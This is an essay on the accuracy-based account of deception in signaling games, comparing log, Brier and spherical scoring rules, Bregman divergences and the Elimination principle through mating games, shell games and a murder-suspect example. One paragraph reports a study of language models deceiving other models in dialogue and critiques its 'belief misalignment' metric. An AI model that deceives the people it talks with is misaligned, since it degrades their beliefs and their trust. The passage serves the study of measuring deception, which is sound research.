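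Fallis and Lewis have also defended a more general principle about evidence and accuracy. In Park's formulation, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, probabilities do not become less accurate if the probability of the true state grows by at least as large a factor as that of every other state. M1 multiplies the probability of S1 by 7/3, that of S2 by 2/3 and that of S3 by 0. The factor for the true state, S2, is neither the largest nor the smallest, so the principle doesn't determine whether the prior or the posterior is more accurate, which is why the comparison with (2/3, 1/3, 0) is needed.

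### A benefit that makes the signal no accident

Under the full proposal, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender in a way that makes it no accident that she sends it. In the two-type game described earlier, which Fallis and Lewis call Game 2, an amphibious female's M1 may fail the second condition. M3 would give her a higher payoff, so M1 may be only a mistake that has not yet died out.

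System 1.2 has no such pressure against M1. Females of every type get 10, the highest payoff in the game, whereas always revealing their type would give them an average of about 4.7. The male is already making his best replies, so the system is an equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis conclude that M1 from an amphibious female is deceptive, because its place in an equilibrium explains why it persists.

They consider the objection that the population might have reached this equilibrium by accident. System 1.1 is also an equilibrium of the game, with the same payoffs, and none of its signals mislead. The replicator dynamics don't favor M1 in System 1.2 either. An amphibious female gets 10 from either M1 or M2, so the share of each signal doesn't change.

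They reply that many equilibria of the game involve misleading signals. Let x be the probability that a terrestrial female sends M1, and y the probability that an amphibious female does. If x and y are both between 1/5 and 4/5 and x is more than twice y, the system is an equilibrium and M1 misleads when an amphibious female sends it. Because x is more than twice y, her signal leaves the true state with a probability below 1/3. The limits of 1/5 and 4/5 keep the male from becoming confident enough about a female's type to leave the beach.

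This reply shows that misleading equilibria are common, but not that the females gain by misleading anyone. They gain because M1 is ambiguous. If amphibious females all stopped sending it, M1 would come only from terrestrial females, and males who learned this would take them to dry land, where the females get 2 instead of 10. But M1 would be more ambiguous if amphibious females sent it as often as terrestrial ones do. It would then mislead nobody, and every female would still get 10.

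The difference matters because the sender is supposed to benefit from misleading the receiver. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) says the proposal requires a signal to benefit the sender by making the receiver's probabilities less accurate. In System 1.2 the females' benefit does not depend on that loss of accuracy. Shea and colleagues' reason for denying that System 1.1 involves deception also seems to apply, since the male still goes to the beach, which works reasonably well with both types. System 1.2 is therefore a better example of a misleading signal than of a deceptive one.

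### Deception outside equilibrium

In a third game, the sender has a clearer motive. Fallis and Lewis again suppose three equally common types of female, but the payoffs no longer match the places in the earlier story, so the table numbers the places instead. Each cell lists the female's payoff first.

| | S1 female | S2 female | S3 female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 10, 10 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Place 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
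| Place 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

Every female would get 10 if the male knew her type, so they would all do best to reveal it. But suppose they have only two signals, perhaps because they haven't had time to evolve a third. At first, in System 3.1, neither signal misleads the male. S1 females send M1 and the other two types send M2. After M1 he goes to place 1. After M2 his probabilities for the three types are (0, 1/2, 1/2), and he goes to place 3, where his average payoff is 6, compared with 5 at place 2.

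An S2 female gets only 2 at place 3. If she sends M1 instead, the male takes her to place 1, where she gets 5 and he gets 0. Once a few S2 females have started to do this, the replicator dynamics will make it more common. System 3.2 is a moment in this process at which S2 females send M1 with probability 2/7. The probability that a female who sends M1 is of type S1 is then

P(S1 | M1) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 7/9

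So M1 moves the probabilities to (7/9, 2/9, 0), as in System 1.2, and the same proof shows that it misleads the male when it comes from an S2 female. This time the misleading signal is spreading, because M1 gives her a payoff of 5, compared with an average of about 2.9 over the signals that S2 females send. Comparing whole rules gives the same answer, since the females' average payoff over all three types has risen from about 7.3 in System 3.1 to 7.6. She has no better signal. A new one would mean nothing to the male, who would go to place 3.

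The deception would work even if the male knew how often S2 females send M1. Place 1 would still be his best reply, with an average payoff of 7.8, because he does better to accept an occasional 0 than to ignore M1. This makes System 3.2 a more convincing case of deception than System 1.2. An S2 female gains because the male responds to her as if she were an S1 female and ends up at a place that doesn't suit her type.

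Skyrms's definition does not count this as deception, because the S2 female gets 5 when she would have got 10 had the male known her type. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the definition is too narrow as well as too broad. Their point seems right, because she had no way of telling him her type. The relevant alternative was M2, which would have given her 2.

The process continues until every S2 female sends M1, a state Fallis and Lewis call System 3.3. M1 then moves the probabilities to (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same shift as in the shell game, and no longer misleads. Places 1 and 2 now give the male the same average payoff, so going to place 1 is still a best reply. If he goes there, an S2 female who sends M1 gets 5 and leaves him with 0, just as she did when few S2 females sent M1. On the accuracy view, she no longer deceives him, because more S2 females now send M1, which makes it weaker evidence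 of S1.

### Why the proposal is not a complete definition

Fallis and Lewis admit they give no necessary and sufficient conditions for either part of their proposal. Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure inaccuracy, so there is no complete account of when a signal misleads. Fallis and Lewis expect the proposed measures to agree in most cases, but the third game shows how the measures can start to disagree as a population evolves.

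Suppose S2 females come to send M1 two thirds of the time. M1 then moves the male's probabilities to (3/5, 2/5, 0). When an S2 female sends it, his log score improves from 1.10 to 0.92, but his Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.72 and his spherical score from 0.42 to 0.45. M1 is misleading by all three scores while S2 females send it less than half the time, and by none of them once they send it more than about three quarters of the time. Between those rates, the scores disagree about whether it misleads him.

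Birch accepts that some signals reduce accuracy on any reasonable measure, but objects that it is unclear what to say about a signal that reduces accuracy on one scoring rule and not on another. He also doubts that biologists could apply such a rule in the field. This second objection seems less serious, because a biologist who knows how common each type is and how often it sends each signal can calculate any of the scores. Those frequencies may be hard to collect, but Skyrms's definition depends on them too. The disagreement between scores is harder to resolve without choosing one. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later offered an account of what signals mean, which they use to explain how mimicry misleads its victims.

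The sender's benefit is also hard to define, because a signal can benefit the sender in one sense and not in another. In Fallis and Lewis's example from Game 2, terrestrial females send M1 with probability 4/5 and M2 with probability 1/5, while amphibious females send each signal half the time. The male goes to dry land after M1 and to the water after M2. The females' rule gives them an average payoff of 5.8, slightly less than the 6 they would get by always revealing their type, so a population of honest females would have no reason to adopt it.

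Yet an amphibious female gets 4 from M1 and 0 from M2, for an average payoff of 2. Under the replicator dynamics, amphibious females will therefore send M1 more often, even though it misleads the male. The rule does worse than honesty because terrestrial females get 0 instead of 12 whenever they send M2. Whether M1 is an accident depends on whether one asks why amphibious females send it or why the population follows the whole rule.

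## One signal under several measures: how much does it mislead?

Fallis and Lewis prove that an amphibious female misleads the male when she sends M1 in System 1.2, but their proof doesn't measure how badly. A scoring rule can measure this by the rise in the male's inaccuracy. The true state is S2, and M1 moves his probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0).

| Score | Before M1 | After M1 | Rise | Rise as a share of the starting score |
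|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, in bits | 1.585 | 2.170 | 0.585 | 37% |
| Brier | 0.667 | 1.210 | 0.543 | 81% |
| Spherical | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.303 | 72% |

The log scores are in bits because the logarithms are to base 2. Changing the base multiplies every log score by the same factor, so it never changes which of two sets of probabilities scores better (*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, 2020).

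When a signal halves the receiver's probability for the true state, he loses one bit of accuracy. M1 cuts that probability to two thirds of what it was, a loss of log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. Only the proportion matters, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is the same loss in bits as a fall from 0.0003 to 0.0002. In a game with two states, however, the first fall adds 0.30 to the receiver's Brier score and the second adds only 0.0004, because he was already almost as wrong as he could be.

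The percentages in the last column don't depend on the units of each score, but they don't show that M1 is twice as misleading on one score as on another. A better check is whether the scores put two signals in the same order. Suppose an invented signal moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), again with S2 true. All three scores get worse, as they do with M1, so both signals mislead. The invented signal makes the score in bits worse by 0.74, more than M1 does, but it makes the Brier score worse by only 0.29 and the spherical score by only 0.24, both less than M1 does. A biologist who wanted to claim that one species deceives its victims more than another would therefore have to choose a score, even if both species were deceptive on every score.

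### Divergence from the truth and quantity of information

The log score has a close connection with the measure that Skyrms used for information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same states:

D(p‖q) = the sum of p(j) × log₂(p(j) / q(j)) over all states

Let p be the truth, with probability 1 for the true state i and 0 for every other state. Terms with p(j) = 0 count as zero by convention, so the divergence reduces to log₂(1/q(i)), the log score of q. A signal therefore increases the receiver's divergence from the truth exactly when it lowers the probability the receiver gives the true state.

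The order of p and q matters. If the truth comes second, the formula divides the probability of each false state by zero. The result is then infinite for every receiver who isn't certain of the truth, so it can't distinguish degrees of inaccuracy among them.

Skyrms used the divergence for another purpose. He measured the quantity of information in a signal by the divergence of the posterior from the prior, in a formula that LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, writes out in full. For M1 it gives

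7/9 × log₂(7/3) + 2/9 × log₂(2/3) + 0 = 0.82 bits

The quantity of information measures how far a signal moves the probabilities. It does not depend on the true state, so it cannot show whether the probabilities move toward the truth. M1 carries 0.82 bits whether it comes from a terrestrial female or from an amphibious female, who misleads the male by sending it. M2 also carries 0.82 bits, but when an amphibious female sends it, the probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 7/9.

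Before Skyrms takes an average, he lists the logarithm for each state and calls the list the signal's informational content. This list still shows the direction. For M1 it is (1.22, −0.585, −∞), where the last entry is −∞ because the probability of S3 has dropped to zero. The entry for the true state is the receiver's gain on the log score, so the male gains 1.22 bits if the female is terrestrial and loses 0.585 bits if she is amphibious. Skyrms therefore already had a measure of how much a signal misleads in each state, although his definition of misleading information also used the entries for false states.

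In a signaling game the sender knows the state, but most people who try to mislead someone don't. The forum post *What counts as a lie?* adapts the measure to senders who are uncertain by replacing the truth with the sender's own probabilities. Under its first definition, a sender deceives if she expects her statement to make the receiver's probabilities diverge further from hers.

Suppose a seller is 80% sure that a roof is sound and a buyer is 50% sure. The buyer's divergence from the seller is 0.28 bits. If the seller's assurances bring the buyer to 99%, the divergence rises to 0.62 bits. The seller has deceived the buyer by exaggerating, even though she believes the roof is probably sound. If the roof is sound, the buyer has become more accurate, so he would not count as misled under a test based on the true state.

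The post shows that this definition fails for a patient who honestly describes her symptoms to a cardiologist. She may expect the cardiologist to become confident in a diagnosis that she has no reason to favor, and so to move away from her own probabilities. The post's second definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the sender expects her statement to make the receiver more surprised on learning the truth. The patient expects her statement to make the cardiologist less surprised. If the sender is certain of the state, both definitions reduce to the log score.

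### Bregman divergences

The Brier and spherical scores are also divergences from the truth, though each uses its own kind of divergence. All three belong to a family that mathematicians call Bregman divergences. The construction starts from a convex function G, whose graph curves upward like a bowl. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it geometrically. Draw the flat plane that touches the bowl at the point b. Everywhere else the bowl lies above the plane, and the Bregman divergence D(a‖b) is the height of the bowl above the plane at the point a. In symbols,

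D(a‖b) = G(a) − G(b) − the sum of g(j) × (a(j) − b(j)) over all states

where g(j) is the slope of G at b in the direction of state j. Different bowls give different divergences:

| Score | G(b) | D(a‖b) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | sum of b(j) ln b(j) | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
| Brier | sum of b(j)² | squared Euclidean distance |
| Spherical | √(sum of b(j)²) | length of a × (1 − cosine of the angle between a and b) |

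For the Brier score, the slope is 2b(j). If a is the truth, with all its probability on state i, then G(a) = 1 and the formula simplifies to

1 − 2b(i) + the sum of b(j)² over all states

After M1 from an amphibious female, this is 1 − 4/9 + 53/81, or 1.21, which is the Brier score in the opening table.

*Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) gives the general result that every proper scoring rule is a Bregman divergence from certainty of the truth, apart from a term that depends only on which state is true. That term is zero for scores that assign 0 to certainty of the truth, as these three do. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) uses Bregman divergences to characterize the measures of accuracy that philosophers discuss. "Further from the truth" therefore has an exact meaning on any strictly proper score, but that meaning depends on the choice of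 G.

These divergences are not distances in the everyday sense, because the divergence between two points can exceed the sum of the divergences along the way. For example, if three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two steps add up to only 2. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the information to someone with some decision to make. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is valid in this sense, but they prove that no ordinary distance between beliefs is, including the Euclidean distance between prior and posterior.

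### Why a signal cannot mislead every time

A signal can mislead in some states only if it informs in others. This limit counted against Skyrms's example of universal deception. Bregman divergences show how much accuracy the receiver must gain in the states where the signal informs to compensate for the loss where it misleads.

Suppose a signal moves the receiver's probabilities from p to q, and q matches the sender's actual habits. Then, among all the plays in which she sends this signal, state i is true with frequency q(i). The receiver's average gain in accuracy over those plays is

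the sum of q(i) × [I(i, p) − I(i, q)] over all states

If the score is strictly proper, this difference in expected scores is positive whenever q differs from p. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a score's divergence as this difference, so the average gain is D(q‖p).

Skyrms's quantity of information can therefore also be interpreted as the receiver's average gain on the log score. For M1, the male gains an average of 0.82 bits over all the females who send it (7/9 × 1.22 − 2/9 × 0.585). His average gain on the Brier score is the squared distance between prior and posterior, 26/81, or 0.32.

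The calculation for the whole of System 1.2 includes M2 and M3:

| Female and signal | Share of plays | Log gain, in bits | Brier gain | Spherical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial sends M1, or amphibious sends M2 | 14/27 | 1.222 | 0.568 | 0.384 |
| Amphibious sends M1, or terrestrial sends M2 | 4/27 | −0.585 | −0.543 | −0.303 |
| Aquatic sends M3 | 9/27 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.423 |
| Average over all plays | | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

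Females mislead the male in 4 of 27 plays, or about 15%, but he still gains an average of 1.08 bits out of the 1.585 he would gain if every female revealed her type. He can't expect to do better by ignoring Bayes' rule. According to Lewis and Fallis, Greaves and Wallace proved in 2006 that updating by Bayes' rule has the lowest expected inaccuracy of any way of responding to evidence, on every strictly proper score.

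An average gain is compatible with a signal that misleads most of the time. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a predator is near on 1% of occasions. Birds always give an alarm call when it is near, and they also call on one in eleven of the other occasions, to scare rivals away from food. The probability of a predator after a call is

(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1/11 × 0.99) = 0.10

Nine calls out of ten are false, and each lowers the probability of the true state, "no predator", from 0.99 to 0.90, a loss of only 0.14 bits. The one true call in ten raises the probability of a predator from 0.01 to 0.10, a gain of 3.32 bits. On average, the listener gains 0.21 bits per call. In these models, a signal can therefore deceive in nine uses out of ten, though it cannot deceive in every use.

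A signal can't mislead badly in most of its uses. The states whose probability it cuts by at least half had a total probability of at most 1 before the signal, so they have at most 1/2 after it. Their total probability after the signal is also the share of its uses in which one of them is true. The receiver therefore loses a full bit or more in at most half of the signal's uses. By the same reasoning, the signal can cut the probability of the true state to a tenth or less of its earlier value in at most one use out of ten. The argument doesn't depend on particular payoffs, but it requires posteriors that match what senders do.

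### Receivers with the wrong probabilities

If the posterior matches the sender's habits, the log loss is finite, because a state in which she sometimes sends the signal can't have a posterior of zero. The loss becomes infinite when a sender does something that the receiver's probabilities rule out. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives an example with invented fireflies. Before any flash, an approaching firefly has a 1/3 probability of finding a mate, 1/6 of finding a predator and 1/2 of finding nothing. Only mates have flashed before, so when the first predator imitates the flash, the receiver's probability of a predator falls from 1/6 to 0.

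The log score rises from 2.58 bits to infinity, the Brier score from 1.06 to its maximum of 2, and the spherical score from 0.73 to its maximum of 1. The spherical score's rise of 0.27 is smaller than its rise of 0.30 when an amphibious female sends M1. By this measure, the flash that gets the firefly eaten misleads less, because the firefly was already fairly inaccurate and the score cannot exceed 1.

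A receiver who gives the true state a probability of zero and updates by Bayes' rule can never recover the truth from later evidence, because the rule multiplies the prior probability of each state and a prior of zero stays at zero. It is reasonable to treat that as worse than any finite error, but an infinite loss is awkward for grading signals. If one flash in a million came from a predator and receivers still gave predators a probability of zero, their average log score after a flash would be infinite, while their average Brier score would be 0.000002.

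One could avoid this by assuming that the receiver never quite rules anything out, but then the grade depends on the assumption. If the receiver still assigns the predator a probability of one in a thousand after the flash, the loss is 7.4 bits, and at one in a million it is 17.3 bits. No biologist could tell these cases apart by watching fireflies. The first imitation misleads under every score, but how much it misleads under the log score depends mostly on exactly how small that probability is.

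Receivers can also assign the wrong probabilities because they trust the sender too much. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception in conversations where a listener takes most of what it hears at face value. The speaker and listener were both language models, and the tasks were showing a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs about a list of true-or-false features. The measure, called belief misalignment, is how much the total distance between those beliefs and the truth grew over the conversation, divided by the number of turns the speaker took. Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 of the dialogues, and their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment. The correlation was 0.738 for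 a measure of how far the beliefs moved in any direction, and between 0.58 and 0.67 for three measures of the statements themselves. The effect on the listener seems to matter to people's judgments, but with 60 dialogues a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence that the direction of the movement matters too.

Belief misalignment is the accuracy test with an absolute-value score in place of a strictly proper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how such a score can go wrong. Someone who gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, has a score of 4/3 whichever is true. Someone who gives all three a probability of 0 has the lower score of 1 and so counts as more accurate, although her probabilities can't all be right. The published figures also need care, because the raw measure is negative when the listener ends up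 closer to the truth, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear over the whole range, 0.5 means no change, and their average of 0.41 for models not instructed to deceive would mean that listeners became slightly more accurate.

### When the scores disagree about whether a signal misleads

The scores can also disagree about whether a signal misleads at all, as in the earlier example where the true state became slightly less probable. In a clearer example, also invented, S1 is true and the signal moves the probabilities from (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) to (0.28, 0.36, 0.36).

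| Score | Before | After | Does the signal mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, in bits | 1.74 | 1.84 | yes |
| Brier | 0.92 | 0.78 | no |
| Spherical | 0.58 | 0.52 | no |
| Symmetric log, in bits | 3.33 | 3.12 | no |

The last row uses a version of the log score that Lewis and Fallis call symmetric. It treats each state as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the log scores for the answers, so it also penalizes probability on false states. It agrees with the Brier score here. The disagreement therefore comes from whether a score depends on how the receiver divides probability among the false states, not from the use of logarithms instead of squares.

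For the Brier score, this effect can be written as a formula. Let f be the total probability of the false states, and let C be the sum of their squared shares of that total. C is 1 if one false state has all of f, and it gets smaller as the division becomes more even. Then

Brier score = f² × (1 + C)

The signal raises f from 0.70 to 0.72, which hurts the receiver, but it also lowers C from 0.87 to 0.50, which helps the receiver more than the rise in f hurts.

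With many states the trade can become extreme. Suppose there are 51 states. Before a hypothetical signal, the truth has a probability of 0.30, one false state has 0.69, and the other 49 share the remaining 0.01 equally. After the signal, the truth has 0.05 and each of the 50 false states has 0.019. The Brier score improves from 0.97 to 0.92, although the truth has lost five sixths of its probability and the log score has worsened by 2.6 bits. Counting this as an improvement is partly defensible, since the truth is now the most probable single state and was far behind a false one before. But the signal is also several hundred times as likely in each of the 49 initially improbable states as in the true one, so it is strongly misleading as evidence.

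The spherical score gets worse too, from 0.60 to 0.65, so it isn't just a rescaled Brier score. To see why, divide the probability of each false state by that of the true state, which gives the odds against the truth. The log score depends only on the sum of these odds, and the spherical score only on the sum of their squares. In the example with three states, the sum of the odds rises from 2.3 to 2.6 while the sum of their squares falls from 4.7 to 3.3. In the example with 51 states, both rise, because the extra weight that squaring gives to one probable false state isn't enough to outweigh 50 less probable ones.

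No choice of score will remove the disagreement. With more than two states, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability of the true state, a result that *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits to Bernardo. Any other strictly proper score will sometimes give different values to two sets of probabilities that assign the true state the same probability. If such a score is continuous, it can improve even when the probability of the true state falls slightly, because a better division of probability among the false states outweighs the fall.

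Under the log score, a signal misleads when it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state. By Bayes' rule, this happens exactly when the sender uses the signal less often in that state than she does overall. Amphibious females send M1 on 2/9 of occasions, and females as a whole send it on 1/3, so M1 misleads when it comes from an amphibious female. One can check this without calculating anything about the false states.

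A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* argues that this simplicity sacrifices too much. A seeker is looking for something equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The thing is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and the seeker heads the wrong way. But the probability for north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because the answer rules out east and west. On the log score, the lie makes the seeker 0.42 bits more accurate. The Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89 and the spherical score from 0.50 to 0.55, which fits the commenter's view that the witness has plainly deceived the seeker.

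Dunn (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy in general in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, which rejects the log score for mutually exclusive states and holds that how probability is divided among false hypotheses can affect accuracy. A defender of the log score could reply that the seeker has learned something from the lie, because it reduces the places to look from four to two. If the seeker has time to search both, the hostile witness has helped. On this view, the lie does harm only because the seeker has to pick one direction, which is a fact about the seeker's decision rather than the accuracy of the probabilities.

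## Three murder suspects: when a standard score counts true evidence as misleading

Fallis and Lewis say in a footnote that their account of deception does not depend on which measure of inaccuracy is right. This is true of their own examples, because all the measures that philosophers have proposed give the same result for them. But they have also found a fault in the Brier score, and when inaccuracy is measured with that score, their objection to Skyrms applies to their own proposal.

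Their example is a murder with three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom did it, but the detective doesn't know this. She gives Tom a probability of 1/7 and Dick and Harry 3/7 each. She then finds evidence that rules out Harry but has no bearing on whether Tom or Dick did it. Her probabilities become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry.

| Score, with Tom guilty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
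| Log | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Brier | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Spherical | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Lewis and Fallis think it obvious that the detective has made progress, and the log and spherical scores do improve. The Brier score, f² × (1 + C), gets worse because f, the total probability of the false states, falls only from 6/7 to 3/4, while C rises from 1/2 to 1 because all of that probability is now on Dick. When the two false states start out equally probable, eliminating one of them worsens the Brier score whenever the true state's initial probability is below about 0.155. Here it is 1/7, or about 0.143, which is just under that threshold.

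With more suspects the result is stranger. Suppose each innocent suspect is three times as probable as the culprit, and the detective rules out the innocent ones one at a time. When n of them remain, her Brier score is

9n(n + 1) / (3n + 1)²

| Innocent suspects remaining | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.43 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
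| 1 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score rises at every elimination except the last, when it drops to zero. Skyrms's definition gave the same pattern for the passer-by who turned over nine empty cups in a row, counting every cup except the last as misleading.

Anyone who wants to repair Skyrms's definition has to take the Brier score seriously. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have both defended it, and McCutcheon calls it the most popular rule, though he says many researchers implicitly accept several rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions on measures of inaccuracy that single out the Brier score, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia.

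### The shell game with unequal cups

Suppose the street performer prefers cups 2 and 3 and hides the ball under cup 1 only one time in seven. A passer-by who knows this turns over the third cup and finds it empty. If the ball is under cup 1, his Brier score rises from 1.10 to 1.13, so on a Brier-based test the empty cup has misled him. Fallis and Lewis had objected to Skyrms by asking, "how could simply eliminating a false state ever take us further from the truth?" In this example it does, if the Brier score measures distance from the truth.

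The same thing can happen in their first mating game if, for illustration, there are three amphibious and three aquatic females for every terrestrial one. The payoffs and the females' rule are the same as in System 1.1, where terrestrial and amphibious females send M1 and aquatic females send M2. M1 now moves the male's probabilities for terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). He goes to the beach because it still gives him 8 for certain, compared with an average of 7.5 in the water and 2.5 on dry land. Every female gets 10, and the system is still an equilibrium.

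When a terrestrial female sends M1, she makes the male less accurate on the Brier score. She also benefits, since M2 would have sent him to the water, where she would have got 0. An accuracy test that used the Brier score would therefore classify her signal as deceptive, although it only rules out a false state. The male benefits too, because M1 sends him to the beach, where he gets 8. Without a signal, his best choice would have been the water, where he would have got 0 with a terrestrial female.

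When an amphibious female sends M1, the male's Brier score falls from 0.53 to 0.13. A terrestrial female follows the same rule and sends the same signal, and M1 supports both types equally. Yet by the Brier score only the terrestrial female misleads him, because her type is rare.

This problem doesn't arise for Fallis and Lewis because they assume that all states are equally probable. They make this assumption for simplicity and say that their framework doesn't require it. But with equal priors, a signal that reduces n possible states to m lowers the Brier score from 1 − 1/n to 1 − 1/m, whichever of the m states is true, so ruling out a false state always improves the score.

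Pettigrew has argued on grounds of accuracy that people should start with equal probabilities. That can't help in a signaling game, where nobody chooses the prior because it reflects how common each type is. Lewis and Fallis point out that it doesn't solve the detective's problem either. Suppose she starts with equal probabilities and then finds a misleading clue that is three times as likely if Dick or Harry did it as if Tom did. Her probabilities become (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), and the Brier score again counts ruling out Harry as a loss of accuracy.

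### Elimination

Lewis and Fallis turn their judgment about the detective into a condition that any measure of accuracy should meet, which they call Elimination. The condition compares two sets of probabilities for the same mutually exclusive states. If the second set gives probability 0 to a false state that had a positive probability in the first, and the ratios among the other states' probabilities are the same in both, then the second set is more accurate.

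The log and spherical scores meet this condition as long as the true state has nonzero probability. Ruling out a false state reduces its odds against the true state to zero and leaves the odds of the other false states against the true state unchanged. The log score depends on the sum of these odds, and the spherical score depends on the sum of their squares. Both sums fall, so both scores improve.

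The symmetric versions of the scores, which add up a separate score for each state, all fail:

- The symmetric Brier score is the same as the ordinary one for these states, so it fails in the same case.
- The symmetric spherical score rises from 1.24 to 1.37 when the detective rules out Harry.
- The symmetric log score improves in her case, but it rises from 3.80 to 3.89 when (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) becomes (1/7, 6/7, 0).

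Lewis and Fallis prove that this is no accident. Suppose a score adds up a continuous, strictly proper penalty for each state and treats truth and falsity alike, so that a probability of 0.9 for a truth costs as much as 0.1 for a falsehood. Let s(x) be the penalty for giving a false state the probability x. Someone with a probability of 1/2 for a proposition expects a penalty of s(1/2) if she keeps it. If she moved to 0 or 1, she would expect the average of s(0) and s(1). Strict propriety makes keeping it the better choice, so

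2 × s(1/2) < s(0) + s(1)

Now suppose the first state is true but has a probability of 0. By the inequality, (0, 1/2, 1/2) is more accurate than (0, 1, 0). Because the penalty is continuous, evidence that rules out the third state must also reduce accuracy when the true state has a tiny positive probability, which violates Elimination.

Lewis and Fallis use this result against a program in the theory of knowledge that tries to derive all rational norms from accuracy. Its supporters want to prove that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that people should update by Bayes' rule. The usual proof of the first norm needs a score that adds up penalties for separate propositions, while Lewis and Fallis argue that a proof of the second needs a score that satisfies Elimination. They know of no score that meets both requirements. The accuracy view of deception doesn't need the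 first proof, since in a signaling game Bayes' rule supplies probabilities that already obey the laws. This conflict therefore doesn't prevent it from adopting the log or the spherical score.

### Certainty about one false state

Dunn rejects Elimination, partly on the grounds that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. But he also rejects it where closeness plays no role. He argues that putting a lot of probability on one falsehood is worse than spreading it over several, and that this loss can outweigh the gain from ruling out a hypothesis.

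Dunn supports this with two ideals, giving more probability to truths and giving less to falsehoods. When the first state is true, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) both do as badly as possible by the first ideal, because they give the truth no probability. But (0, 1, 0) does worse by the second ideal, because it gives a falsehood probability 1, whereas (0, 1/2, 1/2) gives neither falsehood more than 1/2. Dunn compares someone with the first distribution to someone who firmly believes a falsehood, and someone with the second to someone who withholds judgment among several falsehoods. Both are mistaken, but the believer's mistake seems worse.

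Lewis and Fallis accept, at least for the sake of argument, that concentration can reduce accuracy. They agree that the detective would have become less accurate if she had moved from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), transferring all of Harry's probability to Dick. But in the actual case Tom's probability also rises, from 1/7 to 1/4, and the dispute is over how much that rise should count.

Dunn also noticed that Elimination as first stated counts the move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) as an improvement. Lewis and Fallis agree that this can't be right and replace the principle with Elimination*. Under Elimination*, ruling out a false state never makes probabilities less accurate, and it makes them more accurate unless the true state has a probability of 0.

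They have an argument for treating that one case as neutral. When the true state, Tom, has some probability, transferring all of Harry's probability to Dick is always a loss, and sharing it between Tom and Dick in proportion is always a gain. As Tom's starting probability shrinks toward zero, the two moves become the same move, which should therefore be neither a loss nor a gain. The spherical score has this consequence, since it gives both (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0) a score of 1. But the argument assumes that proportional sharing is always a gain, which Dunn denies, so it explains what Elimination requires without giving an independent reason to accept it.

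Much therefore depends on the case of a detective who has wrongly ruled out Tom. She suspects Dick and Harry equally, then rules out Harry and becomes certain that Dick did it. Dunn thinks this makes her less accurate. If so, then on any score that is finite and continuous at those probabilities, she would also become less accurate if she had started with a very small suspicion of Tom, and Elimination is false. Lewis and Fallis have to say that becoming certain about Dick does not make her less accurate. They admit that it is less intuitive for the penalty for concentration to disappear as the probability of the truth approaches zero, but they think it is unavoidable.

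Dunn's verdict on this detective is plausible, but it shows only that Elimination fails when the truth is improbable enough, which doesn't justify using the Brier score. Dunn also discusses a case in which the truth starts at 1/4 and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) becomes (1/3, 2/3, 0). The Brier score worsens there too, but the symmetric log score improves. The log score worsens only in more lopsided cases, such as when (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0). Dunn says where to draw the line is a subtle matter and doesn't choose between the scores. That may be acceptable in a general theory of accuracy, but a definition of deception has to determine whether the terrestrial female misled the male.

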